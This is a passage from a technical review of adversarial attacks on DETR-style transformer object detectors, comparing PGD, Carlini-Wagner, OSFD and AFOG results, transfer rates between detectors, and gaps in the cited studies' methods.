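| KITTI, R50 | 0.378 | 0.044 | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| KITTI, R50-DC5 | 0.352 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.064 |
| KITTI, R101 | 0.367 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| KITTI, R101-DC5 | 0.383 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.065 |

Nazeri and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on COCO, comparable to PGD but with smaller changes to the image. On COCO, their attack is more effective than PGD with the smaller step size on all four models. Compared with PGD at the larger step size, it is clearly more effective on the two dilated models and slightly less effective on the other two. On KITTI, PGD is more effective on every model at either step size. They describe their attack's KITTI results as comparable to those of the Carlini-Wagner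 attack, which is true of that attack's weakest setting, $c=1$. At $c=5$, Carlini-Wagner leaves a lower score on all four models.

The claim about smaller changes rests on sample images, and the paper reports no distances. The comparison also depends on how one measures a change. If PGD moves all 2.46 million colour values of the example photograph by 10/255, the Euclidean distance from the original is about 61. Changing about 3,800 of those values from 0 to 1 gives the same distance but might appear as scattered bright dots. An attack that penalises Euclidean distance can therefore look better than PGD on that measure while changing individual pixels much more than PGD is allowed to. A fair test would give both attacks the same limit on the same measure and the same amount of computation, but here PGD had ten gradient steps and the new attack had 200.

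Nazeri and colleagues' own attack leaves lower scores on the dilated models than on the plain ones, with 0.047 against 0.084 for R50 and 0.034 against 0.063 for R101. They write that dilation has no obvious effect on robustness, which is correct for PGD, whose strongest setting leaves 0.070 on the plain R50 and 0.073 on its dilated version. The gap under their own attack is also absent on KITTI. Where it does appear, the finer grid may give the box losses more to exploit, or the attack may simply have changed these images more, for example because the unsigned opening step was larger. Measuring how much the attack changed the images for each model would show which explanation is right.

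The comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack at $c=1$ comes closest to testing what the opening step, the box losses and the earlier layers add, because the new attack uses $c=0.8$ and the same number of steps. On COCO, the mean score over the four models is 0.128 under the older attack and 0.057 under the new one. On KITTI, the means are 0.065 and 0.066. The additions therefore more than halve the score on COCO and make almost no difference on KITTI. The comparison is rough, since the unreported weight $\omega_2$ also multiplies $c$. Still, if attacking the decoder's earlier layers exposed a general weakness of DETR, the new attack should also do better than the older one on KITTI. The weights may suit COCO better, or the weaker KITTI models' scores may have been too low to fall much further under any attack, although PGD did lower them further.

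### What an ablation would have to show

An ablation removes the parts of a method one at a time to find out which of them matter. The preprint contains none for this attack, so its results cannot show whether the gain on COCO comes from the boxes, the earlier decoder layers or the opening step. Five versions would be enough to separate them:

| Opening step | Box losses in the second stage | What the comparison with the row above isolates |
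|---|---|---|
| None | None | (Carlini-Wagner on the labels alone) |
| Final layer's class loss | None | The opening step |
| All layers' class losses | None | The earlier layers' labels |
| All layers' class losses | Final layer | The boxes |
| All layers' class losses | All layers | The earlier layers' boxes |

Each version would need its own search for the best weights, because weights that suit the full attack could make the reduced versions look worse than they are. All five should use the same number of steps, the same matching rule and the same limit on distance from the original photograph.

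Attacking the earlier decoder layers as well as the last may not help much, because DETR uses only the last layer's output. Within a given budget, the change that most damages that output is by definition at least as damaging to it as a change chosen to harm all six layers together. Including the earlier layers can therefore help only by making a damaging change easier to find. This is possible, since the gradient from layer 2 passes through fewer layers on its way to the image, and the same shortcut helps DETR learn during training. A longer search, or several searches from different starting points, might bring the same benefit without the intermediate losses, so an ablation should include that option.

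Even a clear gain from the intermediate losses would not prove that the decoder's hidden states are DETR's weak point. The object queries start out the same for every image, so the decoder receives the image only through the encoder's output. The attack must therefore act through the backbone and encoder first, whichever layers supply the losses. The decoder would be the weak point only if it magnified small errors in the encoder's output.

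One can test that by exchanging hidden states between two runs of DETR, one on the clean photograph and one on the attacked version. After decoder layer 3, the clean hidden states replace those in the attacked run, while the last three layers still use the attacked encoder output. If the dog and the bicycle are still missing at the end, the encoder output is corrupt enough to ruin correct hidden states within three layers. If the objects reappear, the damage was mostly in the hidden states from layers 1 to 3. The opposite exchange puts the attacked hidden states into the clean run and shows whether the later layers can correct them.

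Comparing how much each attack changes the encoder's output would help test whether the decoder is the weak point. If it is, an attack that targets the decoder's layers should cause the same loss of AP with a smaller change than an attack on the final labels does. Random changes of the same size, added directly to the encoder's output, would serve as a control.

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked the attention in each of the encoder's six layers separately and then in all six at once. Attacking the last layer alone worked as well as attacking all six. If the decoder behaves the same way, most of the gain on COCO would have to come from the box losses on the final output or from the opening step.

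## Whether an attack built on one detector works on another

The results in the previous section all come from white-box attacks. Nazeri and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, which build the altered image on a surrogate model and then use it against a different one. They tested transfer between versions of DETR and from DETR to Faster R-CNN. Other studies test transfer from convolutional detectors to DETR and between DETR and DINO.

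### The transfer rate

Nazeri and colleagues measure how much of the damage carries over. If an attacker builds the altered images on model $n$ and then tries them on model $m$, the transfer rate is

$$\mathrm{TR}_{m,n} = \frac{\mathrm{AP}^{m}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}^{m}_{\text{adv}(n)}}{\mathrm{AP}^{n}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}^{n}_{\text{adv}(n)}} .$$

This is the AP that the tested model loses, divided by the AP that the attacker's own model loses on the same images.

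PGD with a step of 0.03 lowers DETR-R50's AP on COCO by 0.325. The same images lower DETR-R101's AP by about 0.345, from 0.435 to 0.090, which is a transfer rate of 106.2%. PGD built directly on DETR-R101 lowers its AP to 0.086, only about 0.004 further. The DETR-R50 images transfer less well to Faster R-CNN, where the rate is 54.8% and AP falls by about 0.178.

Rates can exceed 100% if the tested model has more AP to lose than the model the attack was built on. If DETR-R101 lost all of its 0.435, the rate would be 134%. Rates can also exceed 100% if the attack did less damage to the model it was built on than it could have. PGD images built on DETR-R50 reduce the AP of its dilated version, R50-DC5, to about 0.079, which is lower than the 0.094 left by PGD images built on R50-DC5 itself, so ten gradient steps on R50-DC5 evidently did not find the most damaging change.

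### From DETR to its variants and to Faster R-CNN

The next table gives the transfer rates for attacks built on DETR-R50. The last column is the rate on Faster R-CNN multiplied by the AP that DETR-R50 lost. "Own attack" is Nazeri and colleagues' attack, which adds box losses and intermediate decoder losses. They tested its transfer only on COCO and only from DETR-R50.

| Attack on DETR-R50 | AP lost by DETR-R50 | R50-DC5 | R101 | R101-DC5 | Faster R-CNN | AP lost by Faster R-CNN |
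|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FGSM, 0.05 | 0.127 | 96.8% | 71.8% | 65.3% | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| COCO, PGD, 0.03 | 0.325 | 109.0% | 106.2% | 109.3% | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| COCO, C&W, $c=3$ | 0.315 | 99.1% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 0.210 |
| COCO, own attack | 0.336 | 99.5% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 43.5% | 0.146 |
| KITTI, FGSM, 0.05 | 0.216 | 77.9% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 84.1% | 0.182 |
| KITTI, PGD, 0.03 | 0.334 | 92.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% | 77.6% | 0.259 |
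| KITTI, C&W, $c=3$ | 0.326 | 88.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% | 0.235 |

Attacks built on the other three DETR models transfer similarly. PGD transfers almost completely within the family, at 94% to 109% on COCO and 90% to 110% on KITTI. The lowest rate between two DETR models on COCO is 56.1%, for the Carlini-Wagner attack from R101 to R50-DC5. Nazeri and colleagues observe that attacks built on DETR-R50 weaken as the tested model becomes more complex, which is true of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner on COCO but not of PGD. If their PGD changed the images by more than the stated limit of 10/255, as one reading of their settings allows, that could also help explain why it transfers so well.

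Transfer rates to Faster R-CNN are mostly between 51% and 71% on COCO. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that FGSM transfers best to this detector, perhaps because a single step depends less on gradients specific to DETR. FGSM does transfer best by rate, but PGD and Carlini-Wagner each reduce Faster R-CNN's AP by more than twice as much. FGSM reduces DETR-R50's AP so little that even a high percentage of that loss is small.

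On KITTI the rates on Faster R-CNN are higher, from 72% to 106%. Nazeri and colleagues note the detector's high clean score there, 0.553, and suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The way the rate is calculated may be enough to explain the difference. PGD built on DETR-R50 removes 0.259 of the 0.553, or 47%. On COCO it removes 0.178, which is 44% to 48% of the 0.37 to 0.40 that a Faster R-CNN of this type usually scores. The highest KITTI rate shows the same effect. FGSM built on R50-DC5 has a rate of 105.9% on Faster R-CNN, although it removes half of R50-DC5's score and only a third of Faster R-CNN's.

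The attack with the intermediate losses has the lowest rate on Faster R-CNN, 43.5%. It does slightly more damage to DETR-R50 than the Carlini-Wagner attack at $c=3$, but clearly less to Faster R-CNN. Nazeri and colleagues expected this because Faster R-CNN has no intermediate decoder losses to raise. The attack still transfers well to the other DETR models, at 87% or more.

All four DETR models share a design, a training loss and a family of backbones. Faster R-CNN differs in design and loss, but the version tested also has a ResNet-50 backbone. It was the only convolutional detector in the study, so the results provide little evidence about others.

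### From convolutional detectors to DETR

Yahn and colleagues classify seven earlier attacks as built on surrogate models. Six of them lower DETR-R50's mAP from 42.1 on clean images to between 12.7 and 28.6. The seventh, GARSDC, lowers it to 6.0 but needs more than 3,000 iterations. The six had a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of AFOG, which lowers mAP to 4.1 when it has full access to the model.

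Jayasundara and colleagues write that surrogate methods leave DETR-R50 "largely intact". That overstates its robustness, since even the weakest attack on the list removed about a third of its score, and the strongest of the six, GHFD, removed 70%. The list also mixes different kinds of evidence. Yahn and colleagues copied the scores from earlier papers, whose clean scores may have differed from 42.1. One of the six, GALD, starts from transformer image classifiers rather than convolutional detectors. Yahn and colleagues label GARSDC a surrogate attack in their table, but their text describes it as one that works on the victim model. GARSDC queries that model during its search, so its score of 6.0 isn't a pure transfer result.

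Patches may transfer better from detection transformers to YOLO models than in the other direction. In tests on pedestrian detectors, *AdvSerial* (2026) reports success rates of 74% to 75% for patches built on Deformable DETR and tested on YOLO models, and 16% to 62% for the reverse.

### Attacking the backbone's features

Many detectors take their image features from the same few backbones and differ most in the parts that turn those features into labels and boxes. An attack that distorts the backbone's features without using the labels or boxes might therefore work on detectors of quite different designs.

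Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, developed such an attack, OSFD. It chooses the altered image $\tilde x$ to maximise

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \big(F_{ij}(T(\tilde x)) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\big)^2 .$$

$F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $N_i$ feature values that stage $i$ of the backbone computes, and $n$ is the number of stages. The constant $k$ is 3. $T$ slightly rotates or resizes the image at random and blurs it.

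The factor $k$ helps determine whether the attack raises or lowers a feature. Suppose that $k=3$ and a feature has a value of 2 on the dog in the photograph. The amplified clean value is 6, so the squared difference starts at 16, and lowering the feature enlarges it. Just outside the dog, the clean value may be 0.1 and the amplified one 0.3. If a small rotation moves part of the dog to that spot, the feature there may have a value of 0.8, and raising it enlarges the difference. The attack therefore weakens the features on the object and strengthens those around its edge. With $k=1$, the difference on the dog would start near zero and give little indication of whether to raise or lower the feature.

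Ding and colleagues tested the attack on 2,000 photographs from the VOC 2012 collection, with a budget of 5/255 and 200 steps. DETR scored 0.623 mAP on the clean images. The table gives its score after OSFD and after TOG, an attack that raises the surrogate's training loss.

| Surrogate | Backbone | DETR after TOG | DETR after OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
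| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.370 | 0.111 |

The DETR in this test has a ResNet-50 backbone. Its performance drops most under attacks built on the surrogate with the same backbone, and nearly as much under those built on the surrogate with a ResNet-101. Other surrogates use Swin, a transformer backbone, or Darknet-53, a convolutional network from the YOLO family. Ding and colleagues conclude that similar backbones have similar weaknesses, but the surrogates also differ in other ways, so this ordering alone doesn't prove it.

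Part of OSFD's advantage over TOG comes from its random transformations. Without them, the attack built on Faster R-CNN leaves DETR at 0.055 instead of 0.004, and YOLOX, a later convolutional detector, at 0.501 instead of 0.144. The choice of target also matters. When OSFD uses the same random resizing as TOG, the version built on YOLOv3 leaves DETR at 0.142, compared with 0.370 for TOG.

In Ding and colleagues' tests, even TOG does much better than most of the attacks on Yahn and colleagues' list, with less than a third of their budget. The scores aren't directly comparable because the photographs differ. But Ding and colleagues added random resizing and momentum to TOG, two standard ways to improve transfer; momentum averages the gradient over successive steps. Older attacks may therefore have done poorly on DETR as much because of how their designers optimised them as because of a real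 gap between convolutional detectors and transformers.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, ran OSFD again on a different set of photographs and counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5. DETR-R50's mAP fell by between 89.5% and 93.4%, depending on the surrogate. The mAP of DINO with Swin-L, a large Swin backbone, fell by 15.4% when the surrogate was Faster R-CNN, 27.3% when it was YOLOv3 and 40.2% when it was a Mask R-CNN with the small Swin-T backbone. The three other attacks in the benchmark reduced this DINO's mAP by at most 4.5%, although one of them, EBAD, reduced DETR's by about half.

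Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO with Swin-L, but hardly for DETR, which lost about as much to OSFD as the convolutional detectors did. A transformer backbone is also not enough to protect a detector, since Mask R-CNN with Swin-T lost 77.6% and 85.5% to OSFD attacks built on the two convolutional surrogates. DINO's resistance could come from the size of its backbone, the backbone's training data, or the rest of the detector. The benchmark has no smaller DINO that would help separate these explanations.

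### Between DETR and DINO

Jayasundara and colleagues included a DINO with a ResNet-50 in their transfer test, which compared AFOG with their own attack. Their attack pushes the encoder's attention towards a corrupted pattern and uses no detection loss. Images built on DETR-R50 lowered DINO-R50's mAP from 49.2 to 17.81 with AFOG and to 12.19 with the attention attack. Images built on DINO-R50 lowered DETR-R50's mAP from 42.1 to 13.20 with AFOG and to 12.35 with the attention attack.

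The attention attack has a transfer rate of 90% from DETR to DINO and 66% from DINO to DETR by Nazeri and colleagues' formula. Most of that difference again comes from unequal clean scores, since the tested model loses 75% of its mAP in one direction and 71% in the other. The attention attack clearly beats AFOG from DETR to DINO, but the gap from DINO to DETR is less than one point, which is too small for a firm claim based on a single pair of models.

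Preprocessing may make such attacks look more effective than they would be in practice. AFOG resizes the photograph before attacking it. When Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR with a large budget of 30/255, DETR scored 13.23 mAP on the attacked images at the resized dimensions. After they returned those images to their original dimensions, it scored 66.56, compared with 80.3 on unaltered images. An attacker who sends a photograph to an unknown system doesn't control how the system resizes it, and an attack that fails after resizing on the model it was built on is unlikely to work on another. OSFD guards against this by resizing the image randomly during the attack. Jayasundara and colleagues do not describe a resizing test for their transferred images.

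### Newer and text-prompted detectors

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, tested adversarial images built on groups of surrogates against a much wider range of detectors. They included Grounding DINO, which extends DINO with a text encoder so that a user can name the objects to find. They used EBAD, an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts the weight given to each by querying one further detector, here a RetinaNet. The perturbation budget was 10/255. The table shows the percentage of mAP that some of the detectors lost on COCO, with random noise of the same size for comparison. The group of two surrogates consisted of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the group of four added FCOS and SSD.

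| Tested detector | Random noise | Two surrogates | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.3 | 15.1 | 23.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 3.8 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.9 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

DETR did no better than a Faster R-CNN whose exact backbone was not among the surrogates. Grounding DINO lost much less, and random noise would have caused about half of its loss under the two-surrogate attack. But RTMDet, a recent real-time detector that is convolutional and takes no text, was almost as robust. Newer detectors often combine stronger backbones with more training data and better training methods. Any of these could explain their robustness, and Nguyen and colleagues call for more research on which of them matters.

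Under the attack with four surrogates, Grounding DINO with Swin-T lost 16.9% of its score on small objects and 8.0% on large ones, a difference the average does not show.

Using a surrogate more similar to Grounding DINO helped the attack only a little. Nguyen and colleagues paired YOLOv3 with GLIP, another text-prompted detector, with a Swin-T backbone. This pair reduced Grounding DINO's performance by 8.0% with Swin-T and 4.9% with Swin-B, slightly more than the two convolutional surrogates did but less than the four did. These figures come from one fairly weak attack and don't measure the effect of computing gradients through Grounding DINO or tampering with its prompt. None of the transfer studies in this section includes RT-DETR or RF-DETR, two detection transformers built for real-time use.

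### Backbone, loss or attention

An attack might transfer between two detectors because the detectors share a backbone, a training loss or a form of attention. The main evidence for the backbone is OSFD, an attack that uses neither a detection loss nor the attention in DETR's encoder or decoder, yet reduces DETR's accuracy almost to zero when built on any of several surrogates. OSFD also did the most damage of any attack to DINO with Swin-L when it was built on the surrogate with a Swin backbone.

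Other results show that a shared backbone is not always an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues also ran EBAD with one surrogate at a time, on 500 images. DETR-R50 lost between 7.2% and 8.8% to surrogates with a ResNet-50 and between 7.5% and 8.2% to surrogates without one. This test reveals little about what makes attacks transfer, because the attack barely works even on its own surrogate. DETR-R50 lost only 8.0% when the attack was built on DETR itself, and it lost 5.5% to random noise alone in their larger experiment.

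Nazeri and colleagues tested attacks on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. If attacks transfer better between detectors with the same backbone, those built on the ResNet-50 versions of DETR should hurt it more than those built on the ResNet-101 versions. The Carlini-Wagner attack at $c=3$ lowers its AP by 0.210 and 0.231 when built on the two ResNet-50 models, and by 0.191 and 0.232 when built on the two ResNet-101 models. The exact depth therefore seems to matter little, but the two backbones are similar and may learn much the same features.

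An attack can transfer without a shared loss, as OSFD does. A shared loss may still explain why the attack with intermediate losses works so well within the DETR family and comparatively badly on Faster R-CNN. That attack uses part of its budget on box and decoder errors that another detector computes differently or not at all. TOG's weaker results compared with OSFD also fit this explanation.

Shared attention is the least supported explanation for transfer between detectors. DETR uses dense attention and DINO uses deformable attention, yet images built to attack either model still reduce the other's score by more than 60%. The attention attack transfers at least as well as AFOG, which would be surprising if the attention attack's effect depended on the exact form of attention. Its gradients reach the image through the backbone, so it probably also distorts features that both models compute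 in similar ways. Jayasundara and colleagues did not measure how much their attack changes those features.

A cleaner test would train DETR and Faster R-CNN on the same images, each once with a ResNet-50 backbone and once with Swin-T. If the backbone matters most, an attack built on the ResNet DETR should hurt the ResNet Faster R-CNN more than it hurts the Swin DETR. If the training loss or the attention matters more, the attack should hurt the Swin DETR more. Reporting the share of clean mAP that each model loses under attack, alongside the share it loses under random noise, would avoid the distortions of the transfer rate.

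## Attacks that alter, hide or invent objects

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient), the comparison attack in several of the transfer tests above, targets labels and boxes together. Yahn and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. The "attention" in its name is a map of weights over the pixels, which the attack learns for each image. This map is unrelated to the attention layers inside the detector, and AFOG also works on convolutional detectors that have none. The general attack is meant to cause any kind of error, while the AFOG-V variant is meant to hide objects and AFOG-F to invent them.

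### Labels from the model's own output

AFOG needs no human annotations. It first runs the detector on the clean photograph and treats every detection with a confidence above 0.5 as a true object. Let $\mathcal O_x$ be this list, and let $D_{\text{cls}}(x', T)$ and $D_{\text{box}}(x', T)$ be the detector's class loss and box loss on an image $x'$ when $T$ is the list of true objects. The general attack raises

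$$D_{\text{cls}}(x_{\text{adv}}, \mathcal O_x) + D_{\text{box}}(x_{\text{adv}}, \mathcal O_x).$$

Yahn and colleagues write each term as the difference between a value for the clean image and the same value for the altered one. The clean value is constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Their equations add the gradient of this difference, while their pseudocode subtracts it. Adding is right if the values are confidences in the correct answer, because the attack then has to increase the difference, and subtracting is right if they are losses, because the attack then has to decrease it.

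Like attacks on labels alone, AFOG can make the detector miss objects and report false ones, but its box loss also lets it target box positions directly. The published examples show missed, false and misplaced objects. But the formula in the paper sums only over the detected objects, so some of the false objects may be real detections that the attack has moved or relabelled.

### The weight map

AFOG keeps two maps of the same size as the image. $P$ is the perturbation and $A$ holds the weights. The altered image is

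$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\,(x + A \odot P),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the maps value by value and $\Pi$ is the same projection as in PGD. The attack runs as follows:

1. Run the detector on the clean image and store its confident detections.
2. Set every weight in $A$ to 1 and every value in $P$ to a random number between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Multiply the maps, add the result to the photograph and apply the budget.
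4. Run the detector on this image and compute the class and box losses against the stored detections.
5. Move each value in $P$ by one fixed step in the direction that raises the losses. Move each weight in $A$ in the direction that raises them too, by 0.1 times its normalised gradient.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times and build the final image from the last two maps.

The chain rule shows what the weights do. If $g$ is the gradient of the losses with respect to the altered image, then wherever the budget does not interfere,

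$$\frac{\partial}{\partial P} = A \odot g, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial A} = P \odot g .$$

If the weights are positive, the first gradient has the same sign as $g$, so the update to $P$ is an ordinary PGD step. The second gradient is positive where the perturbation already points in a harmful direction and negative where it points the opposite way.

Suppose a pixel has a perturbation of 3/255 and a weight of 1, the step size is 2/255, and the normalised gradient for the weight has a magnitude of 1. If a brighter pixel would raise the losses, the perturbation rises to 5/255 and the weight to 1.1, so the pixel changes by 5.5/255 in total. If a darker pixel would raise them, the perturbation falls to 1/255 and the weight to 0.9, so the total change is 0.9/255. The weights also change fastest where the losses are most sensitive, because their update keeps the gradient's relative size, whereas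 the update to $P$ uses only the gradient's sign.

A large weight cannot take a pixel past the budget. With a weight of 2 and a perturbation of 6/255, the product is 12/255, but the projection cuts it to 8/255. The map can only bring useful pixels to the limit sooner and hold others back. In the paper's examples, it first highlights the main objects and then spreads to their surroundings, including a patch of sky above a boat.

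### Hiding every object

Both variants replace the list of true objects with a false one and lower the losses instead of raising them. Targeted attacks on detectors usually differ from untargeted ones in this way, as *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) also explains. AFOG-V uses an empty list, an idea from *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to YOLOv3 and SSD. YOLOv3 gives each candidate box a separate objectness score, and with an empty list the only remaining loss penalises high objectness where there is no object.

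DETR has no such score, so the no-object class takes over. DETR pads the empty list with 100 entries of $\varnothing$, and its box loss covers only slots with a real object as their target. The whole training loss shrinks to

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log \hat p_i(\varnothing),$$

and hiding objects becomes a matter of pushing every query towards $\varnothing$. The matching also stops mattering. Every way of pairing 100 queries with 100 identical empty entries has the same cost and the same result, so the target of a query can't change halfway through the attack, as it did when the bicycle passed from query B to query C.

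The pseudocode for AFOG-V still lists a box loss, and Yahn and colleagues do not explain what it contributes when the list of objects is empty. By Carion and colleagues' definition, it is zero. Their recipe also divides all losses by the number of objects, which is zero here, so any working implementation has to divide by some other number. DETR's tenfold reduction of the loss for empty slots does not affect this attack, because it scales all 100 terms equally and the perturbation depends only on the sign of the gradient.

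Deformable DETR and DINO have no separate output for $\varnothing$. They give each class its own score between 0 and 1, and a slot is empty when all its scores are low. Against these models, AFOG-V has to lower every class score in every slot.

AFOG-V also has the advantage of concentrating on the confident detections that still need hiding. The general AFOG, like the opening step of Nazeri and colleagues' attack, gives these detections little weight. For a dog detected with a probability of 0.99, the general AFOG's class loss has a gradient of only 0.01 on the dog logit, whereas AFOG-V's loss, $-\log \hat p(\varnothing)$, has a gradient of about 0.99. The difference should be larger in Deformable DETR and DINO, because they use the focal loss, which multiplies the loss for a correct label by a power of $1-p$. The factor is normally $(1-p)^2$, which is 1/10,000 at a confidence of 0.99.

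An attacker can also hide a single object by deleting only that object from the list. In the photograph of the dog and the bicycle, deleting the bicycle would leave the dog on the list with its box loss. Every other slot would have $\varnothing$ as its target, including query C, the runner-up that might otherwise have detected the bicycle after B failed. Yahn and colleagues tested only the version that hides everything.

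### Inventing objects

AFOG-F drops the threshold of 0.5. It adds even the detector's weakest predictions to the list of true objects, sets the confidence of each to 1, and lowers the losses computed against this list. Suppose an empty slot assigns a probability of 0.97 to $\varnothing$ and 0.01 to "chair", and its box is in the corner of the photograph. If the list includes that prediction, the attack tries to push DETR's confidence in a chair there towards 1.

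In DETR, AFOG-F should mostly change the labels, although Yahn and colleagues describe it as an attack on the detector's boxes. Each entry on the list came from one of the slots, so that slot's box fits it almost perfectly at the start and the box loss is close to zero. After that, the box loss mainly keeps the boxes in place while the class loss moves probability from $\varnothing$ to the runner-up labels.

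Chow and colleagues had invented objects differently, with a fabrication attack that keeps the clean detections as the list and raises the whole training loss, much like the general AFOG. In a related paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), the attack follows the gradient of the objectness loss alone. In both versions, a convolutional detector starts with many candidate boxes that could become false objects.

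DETR outputs at most 100 boxes, so an attacker can add no more than 98 false objects if the dog and the bicycle keep their slots. Deformable DETR has 300 slots, but COCO's scoring counts only the 100 most confident boxes in each image. The 100-box limit does little to protect real detections on ordinary photographs, because about 93 slots are free and a false object doesn't have to displace a true one. On an average COCO image, AFOG-V has to change the output of about seven slots, while AFOG-F would have to change the other 93.

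AFOG-F also keeps the true detections on its list, and lowering the losses makes the detector more certain of them, which works against a low mAP. In one example, a person in the middle of the image survives AFOG-F. Yahn and colleagues count this as a failure to disrupt the detection, but the attack's objective favours keeping it.

Average precision then depends on whether the true or the false boxes rank higher. Suppose a set of images contains ten dogs and DETR finds them all with a confidence of 0.90. If an attack adds 90 false dogs at 0.80, average precision stays at 1, because all ten true dogs rank above the false ones. If the false dogs have a confidence of 0.95, average precision drops to 0.10, though the detector still finds every dog. A low mAP under AFOG-F means either that the false objects outrank the true ones or that the attack has damaged the true detections, and Yahn and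 colleagues do not report the counts needed to distinguish these cases.

### Results on twelve detectors

Yahn and colleagues ran all three attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps. They report using 5,000 images from COCO's "test-dev" set, but 5,000 is the size of the validation set. Jayasundara and colleagues, who follow the same setup, use the validation set.

Seven of the twelve detectors are versions of DINO with different backbones. Three of those backbones (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and InternImage) are convolutional. The last two columns show what percentage of its clean mAP each detector keeps, first under the general attack and then under whichever of the three attacks lowers its mAP most.

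| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | AFOG-F | Kept, AFOG | Kept, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 10% | 10% |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 | 12% | 12% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 11% | 3% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 11% | 3% |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 35% | 3% |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7% | 2% |
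| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 7% | 3% |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 13% | 4% |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 13% | 5% |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 12% | 4% |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 20% | 7% |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 41% | 6% |

Under the general attack alone, the detectors differ widely. DETA keeps 41% of its score, and the DINO with a ViTDet backbone keeps 7%. Under the worst of the three attacks, no detector scores above 5.1, and the two original DETRs, which have the lowest clean scores, keep the largest share of their scores. Size offers limited protection. EVA has more than a billion parameters, about 26 times as many as DETR-R50, and still drops from 62.1 to 4.1. The ViTDet version of DINO has the largest relative drop, from 54.9 to 0.9. That is a factor of about 60, well above the paper's stated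 maximum of 37.8.

AFOG-V does more damage than the general attack on every detector except DETR-R50. The two attacks leave almost the same score on the two original DETRs, but on the other ten detectors AFOG-V leaves less than half the score that the general attack does. This fits the argument about gradients, since the original DETRs use plain cross-entropy, where confident detections still give the general attack usable gradients. It doesn't prove the argument, because the detectors differ in many other ways.

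The remaining score under AFOG-V may come from detections that no one would see. COCO's scoring has no confidence threshold, so a bicycle detected with a confidence of 0.02 can still count as found if it ranks above the false boxes. At a threshold of 0.5, the same photograph might show no detections. In the published examples, which cover two detectors, AFOG-V removes every detection except one small person in a corner.

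AFOG-F leaves every detector except AlignDETR with a higher score than AFOG-V does. Chow and colleagues found the same order when they attacked YOLOv3 on COCO with the same budget and number of steps. Their vanishing attack reduced its mAP from 54.89 to 0.51, and their fabrication attack reduced it to 5.89. Detectors other than transformers can also collapse almost completely. On the VOC photographs, the general AFOG lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 2.4 and that of SSD-300 from 76.1 to 0.5.

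### Why AlignDETR and DETA seem robust

AlignDETR and the smallest DINO in the table have the same ResNet-50 backbone and the same number of parameters. Under the general attack, AlignDETR scores 18.1 and DINO scores 5.3. Their scores are nearly equal under AFOG-V, at 1.6 and 1.5, and DINO scores higher under AFOG-F, at 6.3 to AlignDETR's 1.4. The pattern is similar for DETA and the DINO with Swin-L, which both have a large Swin backbone. DETA scores 25.6 under the general attack and DINO scores 7.3. The gap narrows under AFOG-V, where DETA scores 3.7 and DINO 2.4, and DINO scores higher under AFOG-F, at 8.6 to DETA's 4.3.

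AlignDETR and DETA differ from the models they are paired with mainly in how they train. AlignDETR's class loss depends on the IoU between the predicted box and the object, so the confidence that minimises the loss is lower for a badly placed box. DETA replaces bipartite matching with a rule that assigns predictions to objects by their IoU, and brings back non-maximum suppression.

An IoU-dependent loss can make the general attack counterproductive. As a simplified example, suppose the best confidence for a box equals its IoU, and a slot predicts the bicycle with a confidence of 0.80 and a box whose IoU is 0.90. Lowering the confidence raises the loss, as the attacker wants. The box part of the attack then shifts the box until its IoU is 0.62. The best confidence is now 0.62, so the attack can raise the loss by pushing the confidence above 0.80. The box still passes three of COCO's ten IoU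 thresholds, and its higher confidence improves its rank. In DETA, shifting the boxes could similarly change which predictions count as positive examples.

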